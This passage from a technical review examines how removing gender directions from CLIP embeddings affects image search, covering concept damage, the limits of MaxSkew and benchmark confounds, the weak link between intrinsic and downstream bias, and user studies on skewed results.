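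An operator can start the list with words that are gendered by definition, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, including kinship words such as "mother" and "uncle". Its visible features should include pregnancy, breastfeeding, baldness, turbans and nuns' habits, as well as beards, headscarves and hairstyles. For a medical collection, the list should also include conditions that are much more common in one sex.

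Operators can also find attributes to test in the prompts that define the edit. Gerych and colleagues' prompts for men mention beards, goatees, stubble and sideburns, while those for women mention make-up, a dress and heels. The average difference between such prompts and neutral ones includes facial hair and make-up as well as gender, so an operator who removes that difference should test how the edit affects facial hair and make-up.

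Software can suggest concepts that nobody thought of. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a network that rewrites a CLIP embedding as a combination of many units. Only a few units are active at once, and some correspond to recognisable concepts. Of six concepts tested on CelebA, "bearded", "blondes" and "glasses" were significantly associated with a CLIP-based classifier's gender predictions, while "black", "hair" and "ginger" were not. Removing gender could therefore also weaken the embedding's information about glasses, a concept few people would list by hand.

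For each concept, the operator can estimate the damage before running any search. Let $h$ be the difference between the embeddings of two prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a man with a beard" and "a clean-shaven man". The share of this difference that projection removes is

$$\frac{\|Ph\|^2}{\|h\|^2}.$$

Removing five random directions from 512 would delete about 1% on average, so a share of 30% for beards would be a reason to look closely at beard searches. A low share is weaker evidence that beard searches are unaffected, because the two prompts may not describe what beards look like in images.

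### Comparing rankings and separating content from stereotype

The operator then runs each query on the original and edited embeddings and compares the top 50 results. Without labels, the number of photographs in both lists shows how much the ranking changed but not whether it got worse, so someone has to look at the photographs that dropped out and those that replaced them. With labels such as FACET's, the operator can count the correct results in each list.

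Gender balance is the wrong measure for these concepts. Suppose a collection contains 50 people in headscarves, 48 of them women. A perfect search for "a person wearing a headscarf" returns exactly these people in its top 50, so 96% of the results are women. MaxSkew relative to equal shares is 0.65, close to the maximum. If an edit lowers the women's share to 70%, MaxSkew falls to 0.34 and the edit looks like a success. But the results now contain 15 men, and only two men in the collection wear a headscarf, so at least 13 of the 50 results are wrong.

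Comparing people of the same gender avoids this problem. After the edit, a search for beards should still rank bearded men above clean-shaven men, and a search for headscarves should still rank women who wear them above women who don't. Gender can't distinguish the people in either comparison, so a worse ranking means the edit damaged the concept itself.

Stereotypes show up in a different comparison, between men and women with the same label. If the query "a nurse" ranks women above men among either nurses or non-nurses, gender is serving as a substitute for occupation. A good edit reduces both differences and preserves how the query ranks nurses relative to non-nurses of the same gender.

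Kinship words such as "mother" belong with the explicit queries, because a search for "a mother" should return women. The stereotype test can use a neutral word instead, for example by checking whether a search for "a parent cooking" favours women over men who are also cooking with their children. The operator still has to decide some cases. For example, a search for "a pregnant person" may reasonably rank women who aren't visibly pregnant above men, since pregnancy is often hard to see in a photograph.

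### Evidence from word and text embeddings

Research on words comes closer to such an audit. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) compares the cosine similarities of word pairs before and after gender removal, using SimLex-999, a dataset of human similarity ratings for word pairs. It also checks the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words and finds no significant change. These are good tests of general damage, but a random sample contains few words like "beard" or "midwife", and an average over all pairs can hide severe damage to those few.

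*A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations* (2019) separates words that are gendered by definition from words, such as "nurse" and "colonel", that are only associated with one gender. It predicts the vectors of the second group from those of the first and subtracts the prediction. This assumes that the first group's vectors contain little besides gender, which seems reasonable for "he" and "she". But "mother" also means a parent, so using its vector in the prediction could remove some of the meaning of parenthood from other words.

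A more recent proposal tries to test removal and preservation together. In languages with grammatical gender, the gender of a noun for an object carries no information about people, while the two forms of a job title distinguish men from women. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) aims for an edit that removes the grammatical signal from object nouns but keeps the two forms of each job title apart. The same combination would suit image search, but the score as printed cannot test whether the job titles stay apart. It subtracts each word's component along the gender direction and then measures the word's similarity to that same direction, so the result is zero for every word. A new probe trained on the edited job titles could test whether the two forms are still separable.

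If an audit finds damage, an operator can remove fewer directions, exempt the affected queries, or protect the affected concept during the edit with a method such as SPLINCE. Holstege and colleagues suggest using SPLINCE to remove gender bias from a language model while keeping grammatical gender. In an image collection, a label for beards could replace the task label, but the edit would then also keep the gender information that beards reveal.

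## Whether bias scores show the harms that remain

An edit that halves MaxSkew changes the mix of people in a set of test results. Whether this helps anyone depends on which harm is being considered and how closely MaxSkew tracks it.

### Five harms and the scores that can detect them

No single bias score covers all five of the following harms. A doctor whose photograph rarely appears in search results loses exposure. A search for "criminal" that returns mostly Black faces demeans Black people. Search results can show men mainly as faces and women mainly as bodies. A classifier can overlook female carpenters more often than male ones. A system can also stop finding people from a group that users search for by name.

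| Harm | Scores that can detect it | Scores that can look good anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal exposure | Bias@K, MaxSkew and Skew, with K close to the number of results on a page | Recall@K, probe accuracy |
| Demeaning associations | Skew for hostile queries; the rate of offensive labels in each group | Skew for occupations |
| Sexualised depiction | Ratings of how pictures show men and women | Every score that only counts men and women |
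| Unequal error rates | Recall for each class and group; worst-group accuracy | Skew, the demographic-parity gap |
| Erasure of groups that users search for | Correct results for explicit queries | Skew for neutral queries, ImageNet accuracy |

Sexualised depiction is the hardest to detect with existing scores. A set of results with ten portraits of men in suits and ten pictures of women in swimwear has a MaxSkew of 0 because the genders are balanced. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Wolfe and colleagues, which found that models trained on web-scraped data often perpetuate the sexual objectification of women and girls. Counting men and women after removing a gender direction would not show whether this objectification had changed.

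Ulloa and colleagues (2022) audited image search engines by measuring the ratio of face to body in each picture, which can detect a milder form of the problem. According to *Perceptions in Pixels* (Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), Ulloa's team found that photographs of men tend to focus on the face, while those of women include more of the body. Gleason and colleagues studied real search queries but dropped 659 that returned sexual images, to avoid showing those images to the workers who labelled the pictures. The choice is understandable, but it means their audit cannot measure sexualised results.

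A bias score that averages error-rate gaps over classes can hide a much larger gap in one class. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* reports that CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder had an average gender gap in recall of 9.3 points across FACET's occupations, but a gap of 48.9 points in the worst occupation. The largest gap was still 47.2 points after debiasing with either SFID or FairerCLIP, and 47.6 points after PRISM.

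Some scores can reward erasure. *ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rates the gender words in the output of generative vision-language models from 0 to 1 and treats 1 as free of bias. The score ignores output that names no gender. After an adapted version of DeAR was applied, LLaVA scored 1.0 on MS-COCO, although all its gendered output referred to men. The printed formula also gives 1 for naming the wrong gender, which contradicts the paper's interpretation of the score.

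### Objects and backgrounds in the test images

Even a score that matches the harm may reflect something other than gender, because benchmark photographs of men and women also differ in what the people hold, where they stand and how the picture looks. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these differences matter in four benchmarks: FACET, PHASE, a version of MS-COCO with gender labels, and MIAP, a labelled subset of the OpenImages collection.

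They first trained classifiers to guess gender from inputs that hid or obscured the person. Classifiers given only a list of the objects in the picture were 71% to 81% accurate, where chance is 50%. Those given the background, with the person blacked out, reached 58% to 66%. Pictures shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, which keep little except colour, gave 56% to 68%. Brightness alone gave close to chance accuracy on every dataset except PHASE, where it gave 60%.

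Hirota and colleagues then altered one feature at a time. They masked 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, blurred the background, shifted the colours or changed the brightness, always leaving the person visible. In a check on 200 altered images, people still recognised the labelled gender at least 99.5% of the time. The researchers computed MaxSkew@1000 before and after each change, using equal numbers of men and women and neutral prompts built from 85 adjectives and 97 occupations.

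| Benchmark, CLIP ViT-B/32 | Original MaxSkew | 10% of objects masked | Background slightly blurred | Brightness slightly changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 0.126 | 0.112 | 0.142 | 0.126 |
| FACET | 0.160 | 0.127 | 0.172 | 0.160 |
| MIAP | 0.204 | 0.171 | 0.213 | 0.204 |
| PHASE | 0.180 | 0.158 | 0.250 | 0.180 |

On PHASE, a slight blur raised the leading gender's average share of the results from about 60% to 64%, a change of 0.07 in MaxSkew. That is larger than some published gains from debiasing. Chuang's calibrated projection, for example, lowered MaxSkew on FairFace by 0.057 with ViT-B/16. If a new set of photographs with plainer backgrounds can change the score that much, a difference of this size between two models tested on different images is weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

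Masking objects lowered skew in nearly every test, while blurring backgrounds raised it. Masking would lower skew if "a photo of a carpenter" matches tools that appear more often with men. Blurring may raise it for the same reason that removing gender can raise racial skew: with less variation from scenery, the remaining difference between men and women has more influence. Hirota and colleagues do not test this explanation of the blurring result.

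Colour helped to predict gender in all four benchmarks, but shifting it usually changed CLIP's scores by less than 5%. A feature that differs between images of men and women distorts a bias score only if the model also uses it to answer the query.

The largest percentages in the paper need careful reading. For generative models, Hirota and colleagues compare how often a model answers "yes" about men and about women to questions such as "Is the person in this image selfish?". Blurring the background increased the gap for one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by 166% on COCO-gender, from 1.1 to 3.0 percentage points. The percentage is high mainly because the initial gap was small.

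They conclude that current evaluations often reflect responses to these other features rather than gender bias. This is a strong objection to using MaxSkew to measure what the model associates with gender, but a weaker one if the concern is exposure. If female carpenters rank low because their photographs contain fewer tools, they are still less visible in the results. An operator needs to know the cause to choose a remedy, since projecting out a gender direction may not change the effect of the tools, and to judge whether a good score will hold for another collection.

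They recommend reporting each bias score together with its sensitivity to such changes. They also suggest a combined score, bias × (1 + αΔ), where Δ is the average relative change and α sets its weight. In their example, a model with a bias of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% is more reliably fair than one with 0.03 and 50%. The combined score ranks the first model as fairer only if α is greater than 2, so anyone who uses it has to justify their choice of α, which they can avoid by reporting the two numbers separately.

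### Which images, which queries and whose labels

A model that looks fair on a whole dataset may still be biased on some groups of images within it. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 versions of CLIP on the PHASE dataset. It measured how much each model's success at retrieving the right captions differed between images of men and images of women, first on the whole dataset and then on groups of similar images, such as sports scenes or people with guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on guitar images.

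The models' overall ranking by gender bias correlated at 0.59 with their ranking on watermarked photographs, but at only 0.29 with their ranking on music, 0.16 on walking, −0.01 on sports and −0.12 on guitars. Some of this variation is probably noise, because a group could have as few as 100 images before the split by gender. Still, an operator whose collection consists mainly of sports photographs should not choose a model by its overall score.

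The choice of queries can change whether a method appears to reduce bias. On FairFace with ViT-L/14, plain projection increased gender skew for Chuang and colleagues' neutral queries but roughly halved it for the negative queries that Gerych and colleagues used. The two set-ups may have differed in other ways, but both lists of queries are reasonable, and someone who tested with only one would have reached the opposite conclusion from someone who tested with only the other.

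Short lists of queries also give imprecise averages. If scores vary between queries with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.03 for an average over ten queries and 0.007 for an average over the 182 adjectives and occupations in Hirota and colleagues' test. But a longer list does not help if all its queries are of the wrong kind.

Labels also limit what a score can detect. Hirota and colleagues use only images labelled as showing a man or a woman, so their results cannot show how a model treats people whom annotators could not place in either group. Disagreement between labellers can also exclude whole occupations. Kay, Matuszek and Munson dropped "firefighter" from their study of Google's image results, *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), because labellers agreed on only 64% of the images. Many showed dark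 silhouettes in uniform, which some labellers marked as male.

Separate scores for gender and race can both be perfect when a combination of the two is missing. If 100 results show 50 White women and 50 Black men, gender and race are each evenly split and both MaxSkews are 0, even though there are no Black women or White men. MaxSkew computed over the four combined groups, with a target share of 25% each, is 0.69.

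Ghate and colleagues found a pattern that a gender score alone could miss. They measured how closely two versions of CLIP and one of BLIP-2 associated six groups with positive or negative words and images. White men and White women had almost the same standardised score, 0.44 and 0.45. Asian women had the most positive score, 1.21, and Black women the most negative, −1.43. A test that used only White faces would have shown almost no gender gap, and an average over all women would have hidden the difference between Asian and Black women.

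### Language models: lower scores and unchanged behaviour

Operators often measure bias in the embeddings because it is easier than measuring what an application does to people. Researchers call the first kind of measure intrinsic and the second extrinsic. The best tests of whether intrinsic measures predict extrinsic ones come from language models.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, made word embeddings more or less biased and trained hundreds of models on them. They measured intrinsic bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares, for example, how close male and female words lie to words about careers and families. They measured application bias as differences in precision and recall between groups, using hate-speech detection in English and Spanish and coreference resolution (working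 out whom a pronoun refers to) in English.

No correlation held across all tasks, languages and types of embedding. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation for coreference with word2vec embeddings, but it disappeared with fastText embeddings. In English hate-speech detection, systems using fastText were 10 points more precise on hate speech aimed at men than on hate speech aimed at women, while those using word2vec were 4 points less precise.

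Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left projection methods out of this study because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that these methods barely change which words are neighbours. WEAT scores could therefore improve without any effect on applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected projection to do worse than the methods they tested, but that remains a prediction.

Part of the mismatch came from comparing different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the application tests. Correlations became moderate to high for coreference but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even with a WEAT score of 0, which indicates no measured bias, the coreference systems performed unequally, with a gap of about 0.1 in F1.

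*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that an intrinsic measure correlated strongly with several application measures when both were computed on the same dataset, but explained only 2.5% of the variation when it was computed on a different one. In its review of this literature, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) likewise notes that an intrinsic score can change while behaviour stays the same.

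Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested projection by removing a bias subspace from the word embeddings of RoBERTa, a language model. They then trained the model further to recognise 28 occupations from online biographies. The intrinsic score fell as intended, but the trained classifier's errors stayed about the same. However strongly they applied the projection, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to classify a surgeon's biography correctly if the biography used "he" as if it used "she".

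Most of the gap was associated with the data used for the further training. If the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of women's recall to men's was 6.5% higher. Reducing the intrinsic bias by as much as the edit did for nurses corresponded to a change of only 0.5%, in the opposite direction from what we would expect if bias carried over. Balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies didn't close the gap either, so those shares indicate a problem in the data, but equalizing them isn't enough to fix it.

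### Vision-language models: two opposite findings

Ghate and colleagues report a strong link between intrinsic bias and retrieval bias in image-text models, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 across 114 analyses. In 28 comparisons, Ramos and colleagues found no statistically significant link between bias in CLIP and bias in the systems built on it. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things.

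In one experiment, Ghate and colleagues gave each portrait an intrinsic score, which measured how much closer it lay to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. For the retrieval score, they took the 500 words closest to the same portrait and averaged human ratings of how positive those words were. Both scores depend on the same image's similarities to overlapping sets of words, so we should expect them to agree.

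They answer that the link isn't trivial because its strength varies between groups. When BLIP-2 retrieved images for the names of groups, for instance, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men. An embedding score can therefore be a much better guide for one group than for another, but these results don't show that the retrieved words or images would harm anyone when the model is used.

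Ramos and colleagues compared bias in CLIP with bias in larger systems built on it. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy and different levels of bias. They connected each model to the same language model, Phi-3, by training only a small network between the two, using the same data each time. Then they measured bias in image captions and in answers to questions about images. The strongest correlation between bias in CLIP and bias in the final system was 0.61 (p = 0.06), and it paired two different attributes, ethnicity in CLIP and skin tone in the final system.

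This is only weak evidence against a link, because with ten models a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The study could easily miss a moderate correlation. Ramos and colleagues attribute the lack of a link to training all the models to fit the same frozen language model, which they say makes the models alike. The average similarity between the models' representations did rise from 0.940 to 0.994, but it was already high, and similar representations need not produce similar biases.

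*Freeze and Reveal* (2025) gives another reason why a bias score for CLIP may not apply to a larger system. Debiasing only CLIP's image encoder reduced the gender gap in the paper's test to 0.00, which suggests that most of the bias was in that encoder. In PaliGemma2, a generative model that combines an image encoder with a language model, debiasing only the text side reduced the gap to 0.01. An operator who edits the image embeddings of such a system may be editing the less biased part.

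*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports a correlation between bias scores and how well models do their tasks, which is a separate question from whether the scores predict harm.

If an application ranks stored images by their similarity to a query, as plain CLIP search does, a bias score computed from the same similarities is a reasonable guide to bias in the ranking, provided the test images and queries resemble those in use. If someone trains a new component on top of the embeddings, the final system needs its own bias test. The language-model results do not carry over exactly, because Steed and colleagues let further training change the model. A classifier trained on frozen CLIP vectors cannot restore a direction that projection has deleted, but it can still learn gender from other directions. In the LEACE test on biographies,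 retraining brought back most of the gap in recall between men and women.

### How skewed results affect the people who see them

Even an accurate measure of the ranking does not show whether the ranking changes anyone's mind. Kay and colleagues compared the top 100 Google images for 45 occupations, collected in July 2013, with US employment statistics. On average, an occupation that was half women had about 45% women in its images. *An Image of Society* (2021) repeated the comparison with workforce data from 2020 and found 42%. The gap could be much larger for single occupations. Langston (2015) reports that women made up 27% of US chief executives but 11% of those in the images.

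The gains from removal are about as large as the average shortfall. In the tests described earlier, Chuang's projection reduced the leading gender's share by about 6 percentage points with ViT-B/32, and SANER reduced it by about 12. If the change went in the right direction and appeared on the first page, 6 points would close the 5-point shortfall that Kay and colleagues found but not the later 8-point one, while 12 points would close either. Neither would close the 16-point gap for chief executives.

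Kay and colleagues also manipulated image search results and asked people to estimate the share of women in each occupation. The results shifted estimates by about 7% on average. Labroots, a science news site, describes this figure as the share of a participant's later opinion that the images determined, with the rest coming from earlier beliefs, so it does not mean a shift of seven percentage points.

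On that reading, a person who thinks an occupation is 30% women and then sees results with 50% would revise their estimate to 0.93 × 30 + 0.07 × 50, or 31.4%. An edit that adds 6 percentage points of women to the results would move the estimate by about 0.4 points, and one that adds 12 would move it by about 0.8. Any change in the results would shift beliefs, but a single viewing would shift them only slightly. If the figure did mean seven points, the effect would be larger, but an edit would have to change the results as much as the experimenters did to produce it.

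Small effects can still matter when very many people use image search and may see the same pattern for years. A single session can't show whether the effect builds up or wears off with repeated viewing. Munson, one of Kay's co-authors, described the effect as established "at least in the short term".

The participants in that study also knew the occupations. Their existing estimates were quite accurate, explaining 72% of the variation in the real shares, which left little for the images to change. Vlasceanu and Amodio instead chose professions that few people know. In three experiments with 130, 137 and 128 participants, they showed staged Google results and asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, people who saw more balanced results were more likely to think of the profession as female-dominated, and chose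 more women in a hypothetical hiring decision.

Images may affect more than people's beliefs about numbers. According to Gleason and colleagues, the experiments in *An Image of Society* varied both gender and race, which affected how interested people were in an occupation, how inclusive it seemed and whether they expected to feel valued in it. These outcomes are closer to the harm of exclusion than estimates of percentages are. MaxSkew can describe the images that participants saw, but it cannot predict how a Black woman considering the occupation would respond to them.

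All of these experiments used real or staged Google results. Repeating one with CLIP search results from before and after gender removal would be simple and would connect the two literatures directly.

### What benchmarks are good for

Bias benchmarks are still useful. An operator can run MaxSkew on a hundred queries in minutes, repeat it after every change to the model, and compare the results exactly, while a survey of users takes weeks. The scores are also stable under changes that should not affect them. Slight changes in brightness moved CLIP's MaxSkew by less than 3% in every benchmark and model that Hirota and colleagues tested.

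Benchmarks are good at finding large failures. Using only face images and a short list of labels, Agarwal and colleagues found that CLIP put images of Black people into non-human classes far more often than images of other groups. They didn't need a user study to see that this was unacceptable. A benchmark can also rule out an edit, since a method that raises gender skew for ordinary queries has not done what it was meant to do.

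Small improvements and scores close to zero are harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues found that many methods for reducing bias did not reliably beat an ordinary image classifier tuned with equal care. They also warned that Waterbirds, a common test of debiasing methods, may be too simple to reflect real fairness problems. A low bias score is a reason to run more resource-intensive tests, but if the score is high, it makes sense to fix the system first.

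### What a deployed system needs in addition

Real queries would show which harms are likely to arise. Gleason and colleagues collected 54,070 different image searches from 643 US residents. Only 1,481 of them, about 3%, were for people without naming a person or a group. More than 30% of those concerned fashion, which benchmark lists of occupations and adjectives barely cover. In eleven of the fifteen largest categories, the people in the results had a median age below that of the US population. An operator who tested only gender and occupations would have missed this age difference.

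The same logs contained 306 queries with words for race, ethnicity or gender, about one in six of the queries about people left after the researchers removed named people and sexual content. If that proportion holds elsewhere, such queries are too common for an operator to treat failures on them as minor. Gleason and colleagues counted distinct queries, not how often people typed each one, and 80% of their participants were White, so another service should use its own logs, while protecting the privacy of the people in them.

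User judgements are needed to identify demeaning or sexualised results, but ordinary satisfaction ratings and clicks may fall after an edit that makes results fairer. Kay and colleagues found that people rated search results more highly when the images matched the stereotype for an occupation. In the existing results, those images also tended to look more professional. It is better to ask members of the affected groups whether a page of results demeans them, whether it sexualises people like them, and whether they found what they were looking for. The answers should be kept separate by group, including combinations such as Black women, because an average would mostly reflect the largest group.

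Error audits need labelled examples from the system's own images. If recall is around 80%, reliably detecting a five-point difference between two groups takes about 1,000 labelled images from each. Doing this for every occupation would be expensive, so an operator has to begin with the classes where mistakes do the most damage, such as a crime-related label in content moderation or a missed diagnosis in a medical collection. A few hundred images per group are enough to detect a gap as large as the one for FACET's worst occupation.
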